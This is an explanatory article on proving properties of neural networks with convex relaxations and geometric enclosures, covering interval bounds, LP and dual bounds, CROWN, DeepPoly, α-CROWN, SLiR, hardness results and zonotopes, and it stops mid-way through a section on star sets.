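# Convex programming and geometric approximation for proving properties of machine learning models

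## What does it mean to prove something about a neural network?

Neural network verification uses computation to prove that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in some set, including inputs nobody has tried. Interest in it grew after 2013, when researchers discovered that very small changes to an image could make an accurate classifier give a wrong answer. Most methods draw on convex optimisation, which deals with problems whose best solution a computer can usually find reliably, and on geometry, which supplies simple shapes, such as boxes, that can enclose complicated ones. In both cases the verifier replaces the network with a simpler object that includes everything the network can do, so a requirement proved for the simpler object also holds for the network.

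### A network small enough to check by hand

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and passes the result, called the pre-activation, through a fixed nonlinear function. Verification research most often treats the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In matrix form, a hidden layer turns the vector v of the previous layer's values into ReLU(Wv + b). The last layer usually has no ReLU. Without the ReLUs, the network would be a single linear function and there would be little to prove. The ReLUs make it piecewise linear, with one piece for each achievable pattern of neurons that are on (positive pre-activation) and off.

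The following network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

z1 = x1 + x2
z2 = x1 − x2
y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)

Two neurons have at most four on/off patterns, so the exact range of y takes only a few lines of work.

| Pre-activations | y equals | Largest value on the square |
|---|---|---|
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| z1 ≤ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 2 |
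| z1 ≤ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

So y never exceeds 2, and it equals 2 along the edge x1 = 1, where the two terms are 1 + x2 and 1 − x2. It is never below 0 because both terms are nonnegative, and it equals 0 at (−1, 0). Since y is continuous, it takes every value in between, so its exact range is [0, 2].

Both neurons are unstable, meaning that their pre-activations are negative for some allowed inputs and positive for others. Each pre-activation can reach 2, but they cannot both do so at once, because z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which is at most 2. A method that does not account for this link between the neurons will overestimate y. Whether a method can prove y ≤ 2 is therefore a fair test, since y can reach exactly 2.

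### From a requirement to an optimisation problem

A specification consists of a set of allowed inputs and a condition that the output must meet for every input in the set. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) writes these as predicates, Φ on the input and Ψ on the output, and defines verification as the question of whether every input that satisfies Φ produces an output that satisfies Ψ. In the running example, Φ describes the square and Ψ is the inequality y ≤ 2.

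Local robustness is the most studied specification for image classifiers. A network is locally robust at an image x0 if the score of the class it assigns to x0 stays above the score of every other class for all images in which no pixel differs from x0 by more than a small amount ε. These images form the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x0, and a proof of local robustness covers only this ball. Rotating the image by ten degrees changes many pixels by more than ε, so the proof doesn't apply to the rotated image.

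Checking a property for infinitely many inputs reduces to finding one extreme value. If the largest y over the square is at most 2, then every y is. For robustness, Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, take each wrong class in turn and maximise its score minus the score of the right class over the ball. If all these worst-case margins are negative, no allowed change can flip the classification. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, instead minimise a linear function of the outputs, and the network is safe if and only if the minimum is at least a threshold d. The two forms differ only in sign, because maximising a function is the same as minimising its negative.

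*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), traces verification methods to optimisation, search and reachability analysis (computing the set of outputs that the network can produce). Many practical tools combine these approaches.

### Tests, attacks and certificates

Suppose an engineer tests whether y ≤ 1.99 holds in the running example by drawing 100 random points from the square. The bound fails on about 0.25 per cent of the square, nearly all of it in a thin strip along the edge x1 = 1. The test will miss every violation about 78 per cent of the time, and the network will pass. When a network has hundreds of input variables instead of two, the violations can occupy a far smaller share of the input space.

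Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) make the same point in *Reluplex* about ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. They judge this insufficient to prove that a neural-network version has no faulty behaviour, because the network's inputs vary continuously.

An attack is a more targeted test that uses the network's gradients to search for a violation. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the violation and moves back into the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. PGD would easily find y > 1.99 from most starting points in the square. But on a quarter of the square, both neurons are off, so y is constant at 0 and the gradient is zero. PGD cannot move from a starting point there, and its failure to find a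 violation does not prove that the property holds.

One can build networks in which attacks usually miss counterexamples that exist. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the report on a contest between verification tools, describes a benchmark called SoundnessBench in which every specification is false. Some of the specifications have counterexamples planted where PGD and similar attacks struggle to find them. If a tool reports a proof of any specification in the benchmark, it very likely has a bug, no matter how many attacks have failed to find a counterexample.

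A certificate is the result of a computation that covers the whole input set. The table of four cases above is a certificate that y ≤ 2. Attacks are still useful alongside certificates, because together they bound the share of test inputs that are robust. The share that a verifier certifies is a lower bound, as Maleki and Adibi explain, and the share that survives an attack is an upper bound. In one of their examples, on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, a combination of two verifiers certified 36 per cent of the inputs and at most 48 per cent could be robust, which leaves 12 per cent undecided.

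### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Definitions of completeness vary a little. The one in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) requires only that the verifier declare every true property proven.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that returns "unknown" for every question is sound. Completeness under the looser definition is just as easy, because a program that always returns "proven" recognises every true property. It is harder to give useful answers while staying sound, and most methods that use convex relaxations give up completeness to do so.

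*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes how such an incomplete verifier works. The verifier computes an over-approximation, a region that contains all the outputs the network can produce and usually some that it can't. If the whole region meets the specification, so does the network. If part of the region violates the specification, the result is inconclusive, because that part may contain no real output. The verifier may also return an input as a possible counterexample. Running the network on that input shows whether it violates the specification, but if it doesn't, we still don't know whether the network meets the specification on all the other inputs.

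Because of this asymmetry, a result of "not certified" may mean that the network is unsafe, or that it is safe but the verifier could not prove it.

### What convexity contributes

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a disc but not a crescent. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. When one minimises a convex function over a convex set, any point with a lower value than all its neighbours has the lowest value overall, so an algorithm that only moves downhill cannot get stuck in a valley that isn't the deepest.

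The exact verification problem lacks this property because of the ReLU. The pairs (z, ReLU(z)) include (−1, 0) and (1, 1), but their midpoint, (0, 0.5), is not such a pair, since ReLU(0) = 0. The set of input-output pairs for even one unstable neuron is therefore not convex, and a large network combines thousands of these neurons.

A convex relaxation replaces the true set of behaviours, F, with a convex set R that contains it, and then optimises over R. Because every point of F is also in R, the maximum of y over R is at least as large as the maximum over F, so it is a safe upper bound, though it may be pessimistic. If the relaxed maximum is 2, it proves y ≤ 2. If it is 2.5, it proves only y ≤ 2.5, which may be good enough for some other purpose but leaves open whether y ≤ 2. The relaxation gap is the difference between the relaxed optimum and the true one, which is 0.5 in the second case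 if the true maximum is 2.

Proofs about neural networks mostly use two classes of convex problem. In a linear program (LP), the objective and all the constraints are linear, so the feasible set has flat sides. In a semidefinite program (SDP), the unknown is a symmetric matrix X, with the extra requirement that X has no negative eigenvalues, or equivalently that vᵀXv ≥ 0 for every vector v. This requirement gives the feasible set curved sides and lets the program represent products of neuron values, which an LP can only bound with linear inequalities. Standard solvers handle both classes in polynomial time, though SDPs need much more computation as they grow.

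A convex problem can still be hard to solve. Zhang and colleagues build on an exact reformulation of ReLU verification as a convex program. The program requires a matrix from a special convex family, and the difficulty now lies in describing that family, since even testing whether a given matrix belongs to it is NP-hard.

Convex programming is also used separately in machine learning to train models. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) rewrites the training of two-layer ReLU networks as a convex program with the same optimal value. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) uses this idea in COALA, which trains a small convex module on top of a frozen language model to match human preferences. The guarantee there is that training reaches the best value of its objective, but a model trained to that optimum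 can still misbehave on an input that the training data did not cover.

### How hard is the exact problem?

The table's method checks one case per on/off pattern, which means up to 2ⁿ cases for n ReLUs. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. There is strong reason to think that no method is sound, complete and fast on every network.

Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a specification is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but no known algorithm always finds one in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size). A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would yield fast algorithms for all of them. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of making each variable true or false so that every clause in a list of short clauses is satisfied. It turns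 each variable into a network input and each clause into a few neurons that output 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false, then adds the outputs. The sum can reach the number of clauses only if some choice of values satisfies them all. Extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1, since the network would otherwise accept values in between. An algorithm that could always decide quickly whether such a network can reach that sum would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

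The later paper *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) found that the hardness already appears with one layer and simple specifications, so depth is not the cause. Its revised version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), added a bound on the size of the numbers involved, which the original argument lacked.

Some problems that are hard to solve exactly have fast algorithms that always come within a fixed factor of the optimum. But finding the smallest change to an input that alters a ReLU network's decision is hard even to approximate when the change is measured in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to the input's coordinates. If the true smallest change is r0 and a verifier certifies a radius r, the ratio r0/r measures how far the certified radius falls short of the true one. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU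 Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for networks with n neurons, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows. When n is 10,000, ln n is about 9.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that even approximating the largest output of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer has on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces. The paper also shows that, under a standard assumption about 3-SAT, no algorithm can in general do much better than going through them all. The running example has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two layers (counting the output), so the formula gives 4, the number of rows in the table. When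 d and ℓ are small and fixed, the running time grows only polynomially in n, but an image has too many inputs for enumeration to be feasible.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves, under a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, that exact verification remains hard in the worst case even when a network's parameters are slightly perturbed. In this setting, an adversary chooses a network with weights between −1 and 1, and random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) is added to every weight and bias. No sound and complete verifier then has polynomial expected running time for every starting network. The theorem does not establish whether typical trained networks are hard to verify.

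That caveat applies to all of these theorems. They limit what an algorithm can guarantee for every network, including networks built to encode logic puzzles. They leave room for a complete verifier that is slow on contrived networks but quick on many that people actually train, and for a fast, sound verifier that sometimes fails to reach a verdict. Weng and colleagues present a verifier of the second kind in the same paper as their impossibility theorem. On small networks, where exact answers were available for comparison, its certified radii were within a factor of two to three of the true ones, and it ran more than 10,000 times faster than the exact method.

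## How do linear relaxations bound a network's output?

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to bound a network's output. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer from the inputs to the output. Suppose a layer computes Wv + b, and the limits on v have midpoints c and half-widths r. Then the limits on the result have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns the limits [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

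In the running example, z1 and z2 both lie in [−2, 2]. Their ReLU outputs, h1 and h2, lie in [0, 2], so y = h1 + h2 lies in [0, 4]. The lower bound is exact, but the upper bound is twice the true maximum because it adds the largest h1 to the largest h2, and no input produces both. Intervals don't capture how neurons depend on the same inputs, so such errors can arise at every layer, and later layers can magnify them. Linear relaxations capture some of this dependence by bounding neurons with linear functions instead of constants.

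### The triangle relaxation

Take one ReLU neuron with pre-activation z between l and u, and output h. If l ≥ 0, then h = z on the whole interval, and if u ≤ 0, then h = 0. Neither case needs any approximation. If the neuron is unstable, with l < 0 < u, its graph bends at zero. ReLU is convex, so the graph never rises above the straight line, or chord, from (l, 0) to (u, u). It also never falls below either of its two straight pieces when they are extended. This gives three inequalities:

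h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Together they describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). All three corners lie on the graph of ReLU, so any convex set that contains the graph must contain the triangle. No convex relaxation of a single neuron can therefore be tighter on the same interval. The triangle's area is |l|u/2, so halving both limits cuts it to a quarter, and tight limits on the pre-activations help a verifier a lot.

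In the running example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the chord gives h ≤ z/2 + 1 for each neuron. Adding the two inequalities gives

y ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The input x2 raises z1 and lowers z2 by the same amount, and here these effects cancel. Interval arithmetic does not account for this cancellation because it replaces z1 and z2 with numbers before adding anything.

### The linear program and its dual

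Applying the triangle to every unstable neuron and keeping the equations that connect the layers produces a linear program (LP) for the whole network. Its unknowns are the inputs and the values of all the neurons. Proving robustness requires one LP for each wrong class. In the running example, the LP gives y a range of [0, 3].

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, use this LP but work with its dual, because they judge the LP impractical to solve directly for every image and every wrong class. The dual of an LP is a second optimisation problem, in which the constraints are combined into the single inequality that bounds the objective most tightly.

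The running example has a small enough dual to write out. Multiply h1 ≥ z1 by a number α between 0 and 1, multiply h1 ≥ 0 by 1 − α, and add the results to get h1 ≥ αz1. Doing the same for h2 gives

y ≥ α(z1 + z2) = 2αx1 ≥ −2α.

Every α in [0, 1] gives a valid lower bound on y. The best choice, α = 0, gives y ≥ 0, and 0 is also the LP's minimum. In general, the best dual bound for an LP equals the LP's optimum, and any other permitted choice gives a valid but weaker bound. A verifier can therefore pick a reasonable α without solving the LP or its dual.

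Wong and Kolter showed that, for a deep network, the dual bound for any set of α values can be computed in one backward pass, nearly identical to backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training. They fix α at u/(u − l), the slope of the chord. In the running example this slope is 1/2, which gives the bounds −1 ≤ y ≤ 3. The lower bound is looser than the LP's, but computing it doesn't require a solver. They wanted a bound fast enough to compute at every step of training, so that they could train networks to be certifiable.

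### Working backwards from the output

Two other groups soon published very similar procedures. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN to compute certified radii. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which comes from abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing programs by tracking sets of possible values through them.

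Both use backward bound propagation. To find a lower bound on an output, the verifier does the following:

1. Write the output as a linear function of the last hidden layer's values, with a coefficient a for each neuron.
2. Replace each neuron's h with a linear function of its pre-activation z. If a is positive, use a line below the ReLU. If a is negative, use the chord above it, because multiplying by a negative number turns an upper bound into a lower one. For stable neurons, use z or 0, which is exact.
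3. Replace each z with its formula in terms of the previous layer, and collect the coefficients.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain. The output is now at least g·x + d, for some vector g and number d.
5. Minimise g·x + d over the allowed inputs.

The last step has a closed form when the inputs form a ball. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x0, the minimum is g·x0 + d minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. For an ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean length of g replaces that sum. To find an upper bound, the verifier swaps the two lines in step 2 and maximises at the end.

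The running example has only one hidden layer, so it doesn't show much of the substitution. Singh and colleagues explain DeepPoly on a network that begins with the same two neurons and inputs, then adds a second hidden layer and two outputs:

z3 = h1 + h2
z4 = h1 − h2
s = h3 + h4 + 1
t = h4

Here h3 and h4 are the ReLU outputs for z3 and z4. The pre-activation z3 is the running example's y, and DeepPoly gives it the range [0, 3]. It gives z4 the range [−2, 2]. Neuron 3 is therefore stable, with h3 = z3, while neuron 4 is unstable, with h4 ≤ z4/2 + 1. The upper bound on s follows by substitution:

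s ≤ z3 + z4/2 + 2
= 1.5·h1 + 0.5·h2 + 2
≤ 0.75·z1 + 0.25·z2 + 4
= x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4
≤ 5.5

The true maximum of s is 5, at (1, 1). Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 7. Using DeepPoly's limits on z3 and z4, with interval arithmetic only for the last step, gives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Getting the bound of 5.5 requires substituting backward through the layers until the expression contains only the inputs.

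The task in this example is to prove that s is always greater than t. DeepPoly's ranges for the two outputs are [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], which overlap, so comparing them doesn't prove it. Subtracting before bounding cancels h4 and leaves s − t = h3 + 1, which is at least 1. Zhang and colleagues recommend the same approach for classifiers, where the verifier subtracts the wrong class's weights from the right class's weights in the last layer and bounds the single resulting output.

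Singh and colleagues also used DeepPoly to prove robustness to rotations, which a small ℓ∞ ball does not cover. A single region enclosing all the rotated images was too loose for a proof, so they divided the range of angles into smaller intervals and proved the property for each.

### Which line should go below the ReLU?

The triangle has two lower sides, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, but step 2 can use only one of them. Singh and colleagues explain that keeping both could make the number of constraints grow very quickly as the analysis moves through the network. DeepPoly and CROWN both choose the side that leaves less area between the lower line and the chord, which is h ≥ z when u is larger than |l| and h ≥ 0 when u is smaller.

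In the running example, u and |l| are equal and both choices leave the same area. CROWN's published rule resolves the tie in favour of h ≥ z, and DeepPoly's in favour of h ≥ 0. The results are quite different:

| Method | Line or lines below each ReLU | Proven range of y |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | constant 0 | [0, 4] |
| Wong and Kolter | z/2 | [−1, 3] |
| CROWN | z | [−2, 3] |
| DeepPoly | 0 | [0, 3] |
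| Linear program | 0 and z | [0, 3] |
| Exact | the ReLU itself | [0, 2] |

CROWN's lower limit is worse here than the one from interval arithmetic. Both are valid, so a verifier can compute both and keep the better one. But the example shows a weakness in choosing each neuron's line by area, because the choice doesn't depend on how the rest of the network uses that neuron.

Choosing by area still helped on larger networks. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, the verifier that Weng and colleagues had presented with their hardness theorem. Fast-Lin always uses a lower line parallel to the chord, as Wong and Kolter do. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, CROWN raised the average certified ℓ∞ radius by 26 per cent, from 0.00134 to 0.00169, but the average time per image rose from 9 to 17 seconds. The limits l and u change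 with the radius, so the verifier must run several times to find the largest radius at which the proof succeeds.

### Tuning the lower line

The lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give each unstable neuron its own slope α in this range and adjust the slopes by gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves them in the direction that raises the final lower bound. This method is called α-CROWN.

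Every α in this range gives a valid bound. When z is positive, αz is at most z, and when z is negative, αz is at most 0, so the line αz never exceeds the ReLU. A slope of 1.2 would fail for positive z, and a slope of −0.1 would fail for negative z. Since step 2 uses the lower line only where the coefficient is positive, and the chord only where it is negative, each substitution can lower the expression but never raise it. The limits l and u come from applying the same procedure to earlier layers, so they are valid too. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, present this argument by induction over layers, showing that if the bounds for one layer are valid and the new lines stay below the ReLUs, the bounds for the next layer are valid.

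So the optimiser doesn't have to converge. With separate slopes α1 and α2 in the running example,

y ≥ α1·z1 + α2·z2 = (α1 + α2)x1 + (α1 − α2)x2,

and the minimum over the square is −2 times the larger of the two slopes. Starting from CROWN's choice of α1 = α2 = 1, the bound is −2. If the optimiser stops at α1 = 0.3 and α2 = 0.1, it has proved y ≥ −0.6, which is true but not the best possible. At α1 = α2 = 0, it reaches the exact minimum of 0. This is convenient in practice, because a user can stop after a fixed number of steps and still have a proof.

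Xu and colleagues note that if the limits l and u on every neuron stay fixed, the best α gives the same bound as the LP. They also show that α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than such an LP, because it can adjust the slopes used to compute the intermediate limits at the same time as those used to bound the output.

In the two-layer network from DeepPoly, using the slope-1 lines throughout gives z3 the range [−2, 3] and z4 the range [−3, 3]. Neuron 3 now appears unstable, although z3 can never be negative. An LP built on these limits proves only s ≤ 6. Lowering the first layer's slopes to 0 brings the limits back to [0, 3] and [−2, 2], makes neuron 3 stable again, and improves the bound to 5.5. Solving two LPs for every hidden neuron, one for each limit, would also give those limits. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on small networks, a method that solves LPs neuron by neuron was orders of magnitude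 slower than CROWN.

No choice of α improves the upper limit of 3 on the running example, because the chord is already the best single line above the ReLU on [−2, 2]. Chiu and colleagues attribute the remaining looseness to the shape that encloses the pre-activations. They call this geometric loss and distinguish it from functional loss, which comes from the restricted choice of lines over that shape. α-CROWN has no functional loss relative to its box of pre-activation limits. But its lines must hold everywhere in the box, including at z1 = z2 = 2, where the two ReLUs add up to 4. No allowed input produces that point, and other shapes, such as zonotopes, can exclude it.

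### What the computation costs

Consider a network with 10 layers of 1,000 neurons. To bound one output, the verifier carries a row of 1,000 coefficients back through ten weight matrices, each with a million entries, which takes about 10 million multiplications. Steps 2 to 4 also need the limits l and u for every hidden neuron, so the verifier treats each of these neurons as an output and runs a separate backward pass from it. An average pass crosses half the layers, so the roughly 10,000 passes take about 50 billion multiplications in total, thousands of times as many as the final bound. The total doubles if lower and upper limits need separate passes.

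Zhang and colleagues give the general running time as O(m²n³) for m layers with n neurons each. It grows with the square of the depth because bounding each of the m layers requires a pass through all the layers before it. Doubling the width multiplies the running time by eight. This growth is polynomial, whereas exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. The constants are also small enough that CROWN could certify a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one CPU core. Running time is still a problem for large images. Wong and Kolter described the intermediate limits as the part of their method that scales worst. Their version needs a pass for every input dimension and every unstable neuron, and they considered it completely infeasible for ImageNet, a large collection of full-sized photographs.

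Faster hardware has helped because almost all of this work is matrix multiplication. A graphics processor (GPU) can handle the passes for many neurons or images at once, and can compute the gradients for α with existing training software. Standard LP solvers don't parallelise as well, so Xu and colleagues replaced them with α-CROWN inside a complete verifier. They report a speed-up of about ten times over LP-based approaches on one GPU. GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly presented in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*, is as precise as the original and much faster on most networks.

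*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) made linear bound propagation easier to apply by extending it from plain layered networks to any computation expressed as a graph of standard operations. The user supplies the model, and the software derives the backward substitution, much as automatic differentiation derives gradients. This software, auto_LiRPA, now underlies α,β-CROWN, which won the contest described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN jointly optimises the intermediate and final bounds and adds a search over cases. According to Chiu and colleagues, this kind of bound propagation scales to networks with millions of neurons.

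### Activation functions other than ReLU

Only the two lines in step 2 are specific to ReLU. The five steps work for any other activation function if the verifier can find one line above it and one line below it on [l, u].

Zhang and colleagues derived such lines for the S-shaped functions tanh, sigmoid and arctan. On the positive side, the curve is concave, so any tangent lies above it and the chord between the endpoints lies below it. On the negative side, the curve is convex, so the chord lies above it and any tangent lies below it. When the interval includes zero, the upper line starts at the left endpoint and touches the curve at a point on the positive side, which a binary search can find. For tanh on [−2, 2], this point is near z = 0.77 and the line has a slope of about 0.58. If the point falls outside the interval, the chord is used instead. The lower line mirrors this construction.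 Certifying networks with these functions took only about 20 per cent longer than certifying ReLU networks.

Many newer networks use less regular functions. GELU appears in GPT and BERT, and variants of Swish appear in LLaMA. Both dip slightly below zero before rising. Deriving adjustable lines for each function by hand is slow and easy to get wrong. (Softmax, which transformers also use, takes several inputs at once and needs a different treatment.)

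Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, automate the work with a method called SLiR. They choose a slope m first and then shift the line up until it clears the curve. For an activation function f, the smallest sufficient offset is

b(m) = max over z in [l, u] of f(z) − mz.

With this offset, mz + b(m) is a valid upper line for any slope m. Replacing the maximum in b(m) with a minimum gives a valid lower line. The optimiser can therefore vary m freely, as α-CROWN varies α. For ReLU with a slope between 0 and 1, the minimum is 0, so the lower line is mz, the same as in α-CROWN.

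The largest value of f(z) − mz occurs either at an endpoint of the interval or where the slope of f equals m. For some functions, a formula gives those points. With tanh on [−2, 2] and m = 0.5, the slopes match at z ≈ ±0.88. The largest value of tanh(z) − 0.5z at these points and the endpoints is 0.27, rounded up, so tanh(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.27 on this interval.

When there is no such formula, as with GELU, SLiR first encloses the curve between two piecewise linear functions. This requires only a bound on the curve's steepness, which limits how far the curve can move between two sampled points. SLiR builds the enclosure once, and can then find the offset for a new slope by checking only the ends of the linear pieces, which is fast enough to repeat at every step of the optimisation. Kern and colleagues also restrict m to slopes that could be useful, since a line that is too steep gives a valid but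 unnecessarily loose bound. Without this restriction, SLiR verified fewer images.

They tested SLiR on small convolutional networks for MNIST, with 100 images for each activation function and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The table gives the number of images verified and the number for which an attack found no counterexample, which is the most that any sound verifier could certify. "Best earlier result" covers α-CROWN and three other methods, some of which don't support every function.

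| Activation | No counterexample found | α-CROWN | Best earlier result | SLiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 92 | 70 | 73 | 75 |
| Swish | 86 | 47 | 76 | 76 |
| Mish | 92 | 6 | 28 | 66 |
| LiSHT | 95 | 9 | 11 | 86 |
| AtanSq | 88 | 3 | 16 | 25 |
| LogLog | 85 | numerical error | 24 | 32 |

Kern and colleagues report that SLiR verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier methods. That figure matches the result for LiSHT, a rarely used function, where SLiR verified 86 images and the best earlier method verified 11. For GELU and Swish, the two functions in the table that large models commonly use, SLiR was about level with the best earlier method, though clearly ahead of α-CROWN. SLiR did better on Mish because α-CROWN breaks Mish into a long chain of elementary functions and relaxes each of them, which makes the network effectively deeper.

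On CIFAR-10, with a radius of 1/255, SLiR verified one fewer image than the best earlier method for Swish and at most two more for any other function. No method verified any of the 56 LiSHT images on which the attack had failed. SLiR gained little where good hand-made lines already existed. On fully connected MNIST networks, its exact version tied with α-CROWN at 33 images for the sigmoid and verified 21 images to α-CROWN's 20 for tanh.

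SLiR usually takes longer as well. On the MNIST network with GELU, it took 647 seconds to set up its first bounds for all the images, while α-CROWN took about 7. After 20 optimisation steps for each bound, the totals were 5,794 seconds for SLiR and 3,488 for α-CROWN. SLiR mainly saves programming effort. It covers the functions that both tools support in 154 lines of code, compared with 1,340 in α-CROWN.

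## Which geometric shapes can stand in for the set of reachable values?

Backward substitution carries one linear expression from the output towards the inputs. A verifier can also work forwards. It starts with the set of allowed inputs, works out the set of values the first layer can produce from them, and does the same for each later layer using the previous layer's set. It then checks the final set against the specification.

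The exact sets quickly become too complicated to store, so the verifier encloses each one in a simpler shape. The boxes of interval arithmetic need the least computation and memory, with only two numbers per neuron, but they ignore how the neurons' values depend on each other. In the running example, the possible pairs (z1, z2) form a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2), and the smallest box around it has twice the area.

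### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a centrally symmetric polytope that consists of all points of the form

c + e1·g1 + e2·g2 + … + em·gm.

Here c is the centre, the vectors g1 to gm are the generators, and each error term ei can take any value from −1 to 1. Neurons that share an error term vary together, so a zonotope keeps some of the dependence between neurons that a box loses. Applying a layer's weights W and constants b turns c into Wc + b and each gi into Wgi, with no approximation. A neuron's range is its centre value plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its entries in the generators.

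Setting x1 = e1 and x2 = e2 in the running example gives z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2, which describe exactly the diamond.

An unstable ReLU needs an approximation. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) encloses its graph in a parallelogram whose top and bottom edges have slope λ. If the bottom edge lies on the line λz, the parallelogram must be tall enough to reach the ReLU at both ends of [l, u], so its height is the larger of (1 − λ)u and λ|l|. The height is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at λ = u/(u − l), the slope of the chord. The parallelogram then has an area of |l|u, twice that of the triangle relaxation. A new error term lets the output lie anywhere between the two edges.

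On [−2, 2] the slope is 1/2 and the height is 1, so each ReLU becomes h = z/2 + 1/2 + e/2:

h1 = 1/2 + e1/2 + e2/2 + e3/2
h2 = 1/2 + e1/2 − e2/2 + e4/2
y = h1 + h2 = 1 + e1 + e3/2 + e4/2

The term e2 cancels, and y lies in [−1, 3]. The true range is [0, 2]. Wong and Kolter's dual gave the same bounds because it uses the same pair of parallel lines. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) describes a tool that runs interval arithmetic alongside its other shapes and intersects the results, which here would give [0, 3].

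### Too many error terms

Every unstable neuron adds an error term that stays in the zonotope through all later layers. In a network with 784 inputs and 10 layers of 1,000 neurons, half of them unstable, the zonotope has 784 + 9 × 500 = 5,284 error terms by the tenth layer. Applying that layer's million weights to all of them takes 5.3 billion multiplications, compared with one million for a single input.

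Order reduction limits this growth by replacing a group of generators with a box that encloses their sum. In the running example, merging e2, e3 and e4 leaves one new error term for each neuron:

h1 = 1/2 + e1/2 + f1
h2 = 1/2 + e1/2 + f2

Each neuron's range is still [−1, 2], but y = 1 + e1 + f1 + f2 now ranges over [−2, 4] because the two halves of e2 no longer cancel. Merging e1 instead of e2 would have kept y in [−1, 3] but widened h1 − h2 from [−2, 2] to [−3, 3]. So the terms a verifier can safely merge depend on what the later layers compute. When the number of terms passes a limit, PyRAT uses heuristics to choose which ones to merge, and users can tune this reduction for each network. According to *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021), many earlier reduction methods were designed for spaces of at most 100 dimensions, far fewer than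 many network layers have.

Zonotopes are still widely used despite this. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes them as a good trade-off between efficiency and expressivity. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, propagates them in batches on a GPU, where the large matrix products are fast.

### Polytopes and star sets

A general polytope is any bounded region with flat sides. It need not be symmetric, so it can fit the reachable values more closely than a zonotope. The verifier can store it as a list of inequalities, but applying a weight matrix that isn't invertible then means eliminating variables to find the new inequalities, which takes a lot of computation. Storing the corners instead makes this step easy, but even a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners.

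A star set avoids both problems by describing the polytope in separate coordinates α and adding a linear map:

{ c + Vα : Cα ≤ d }

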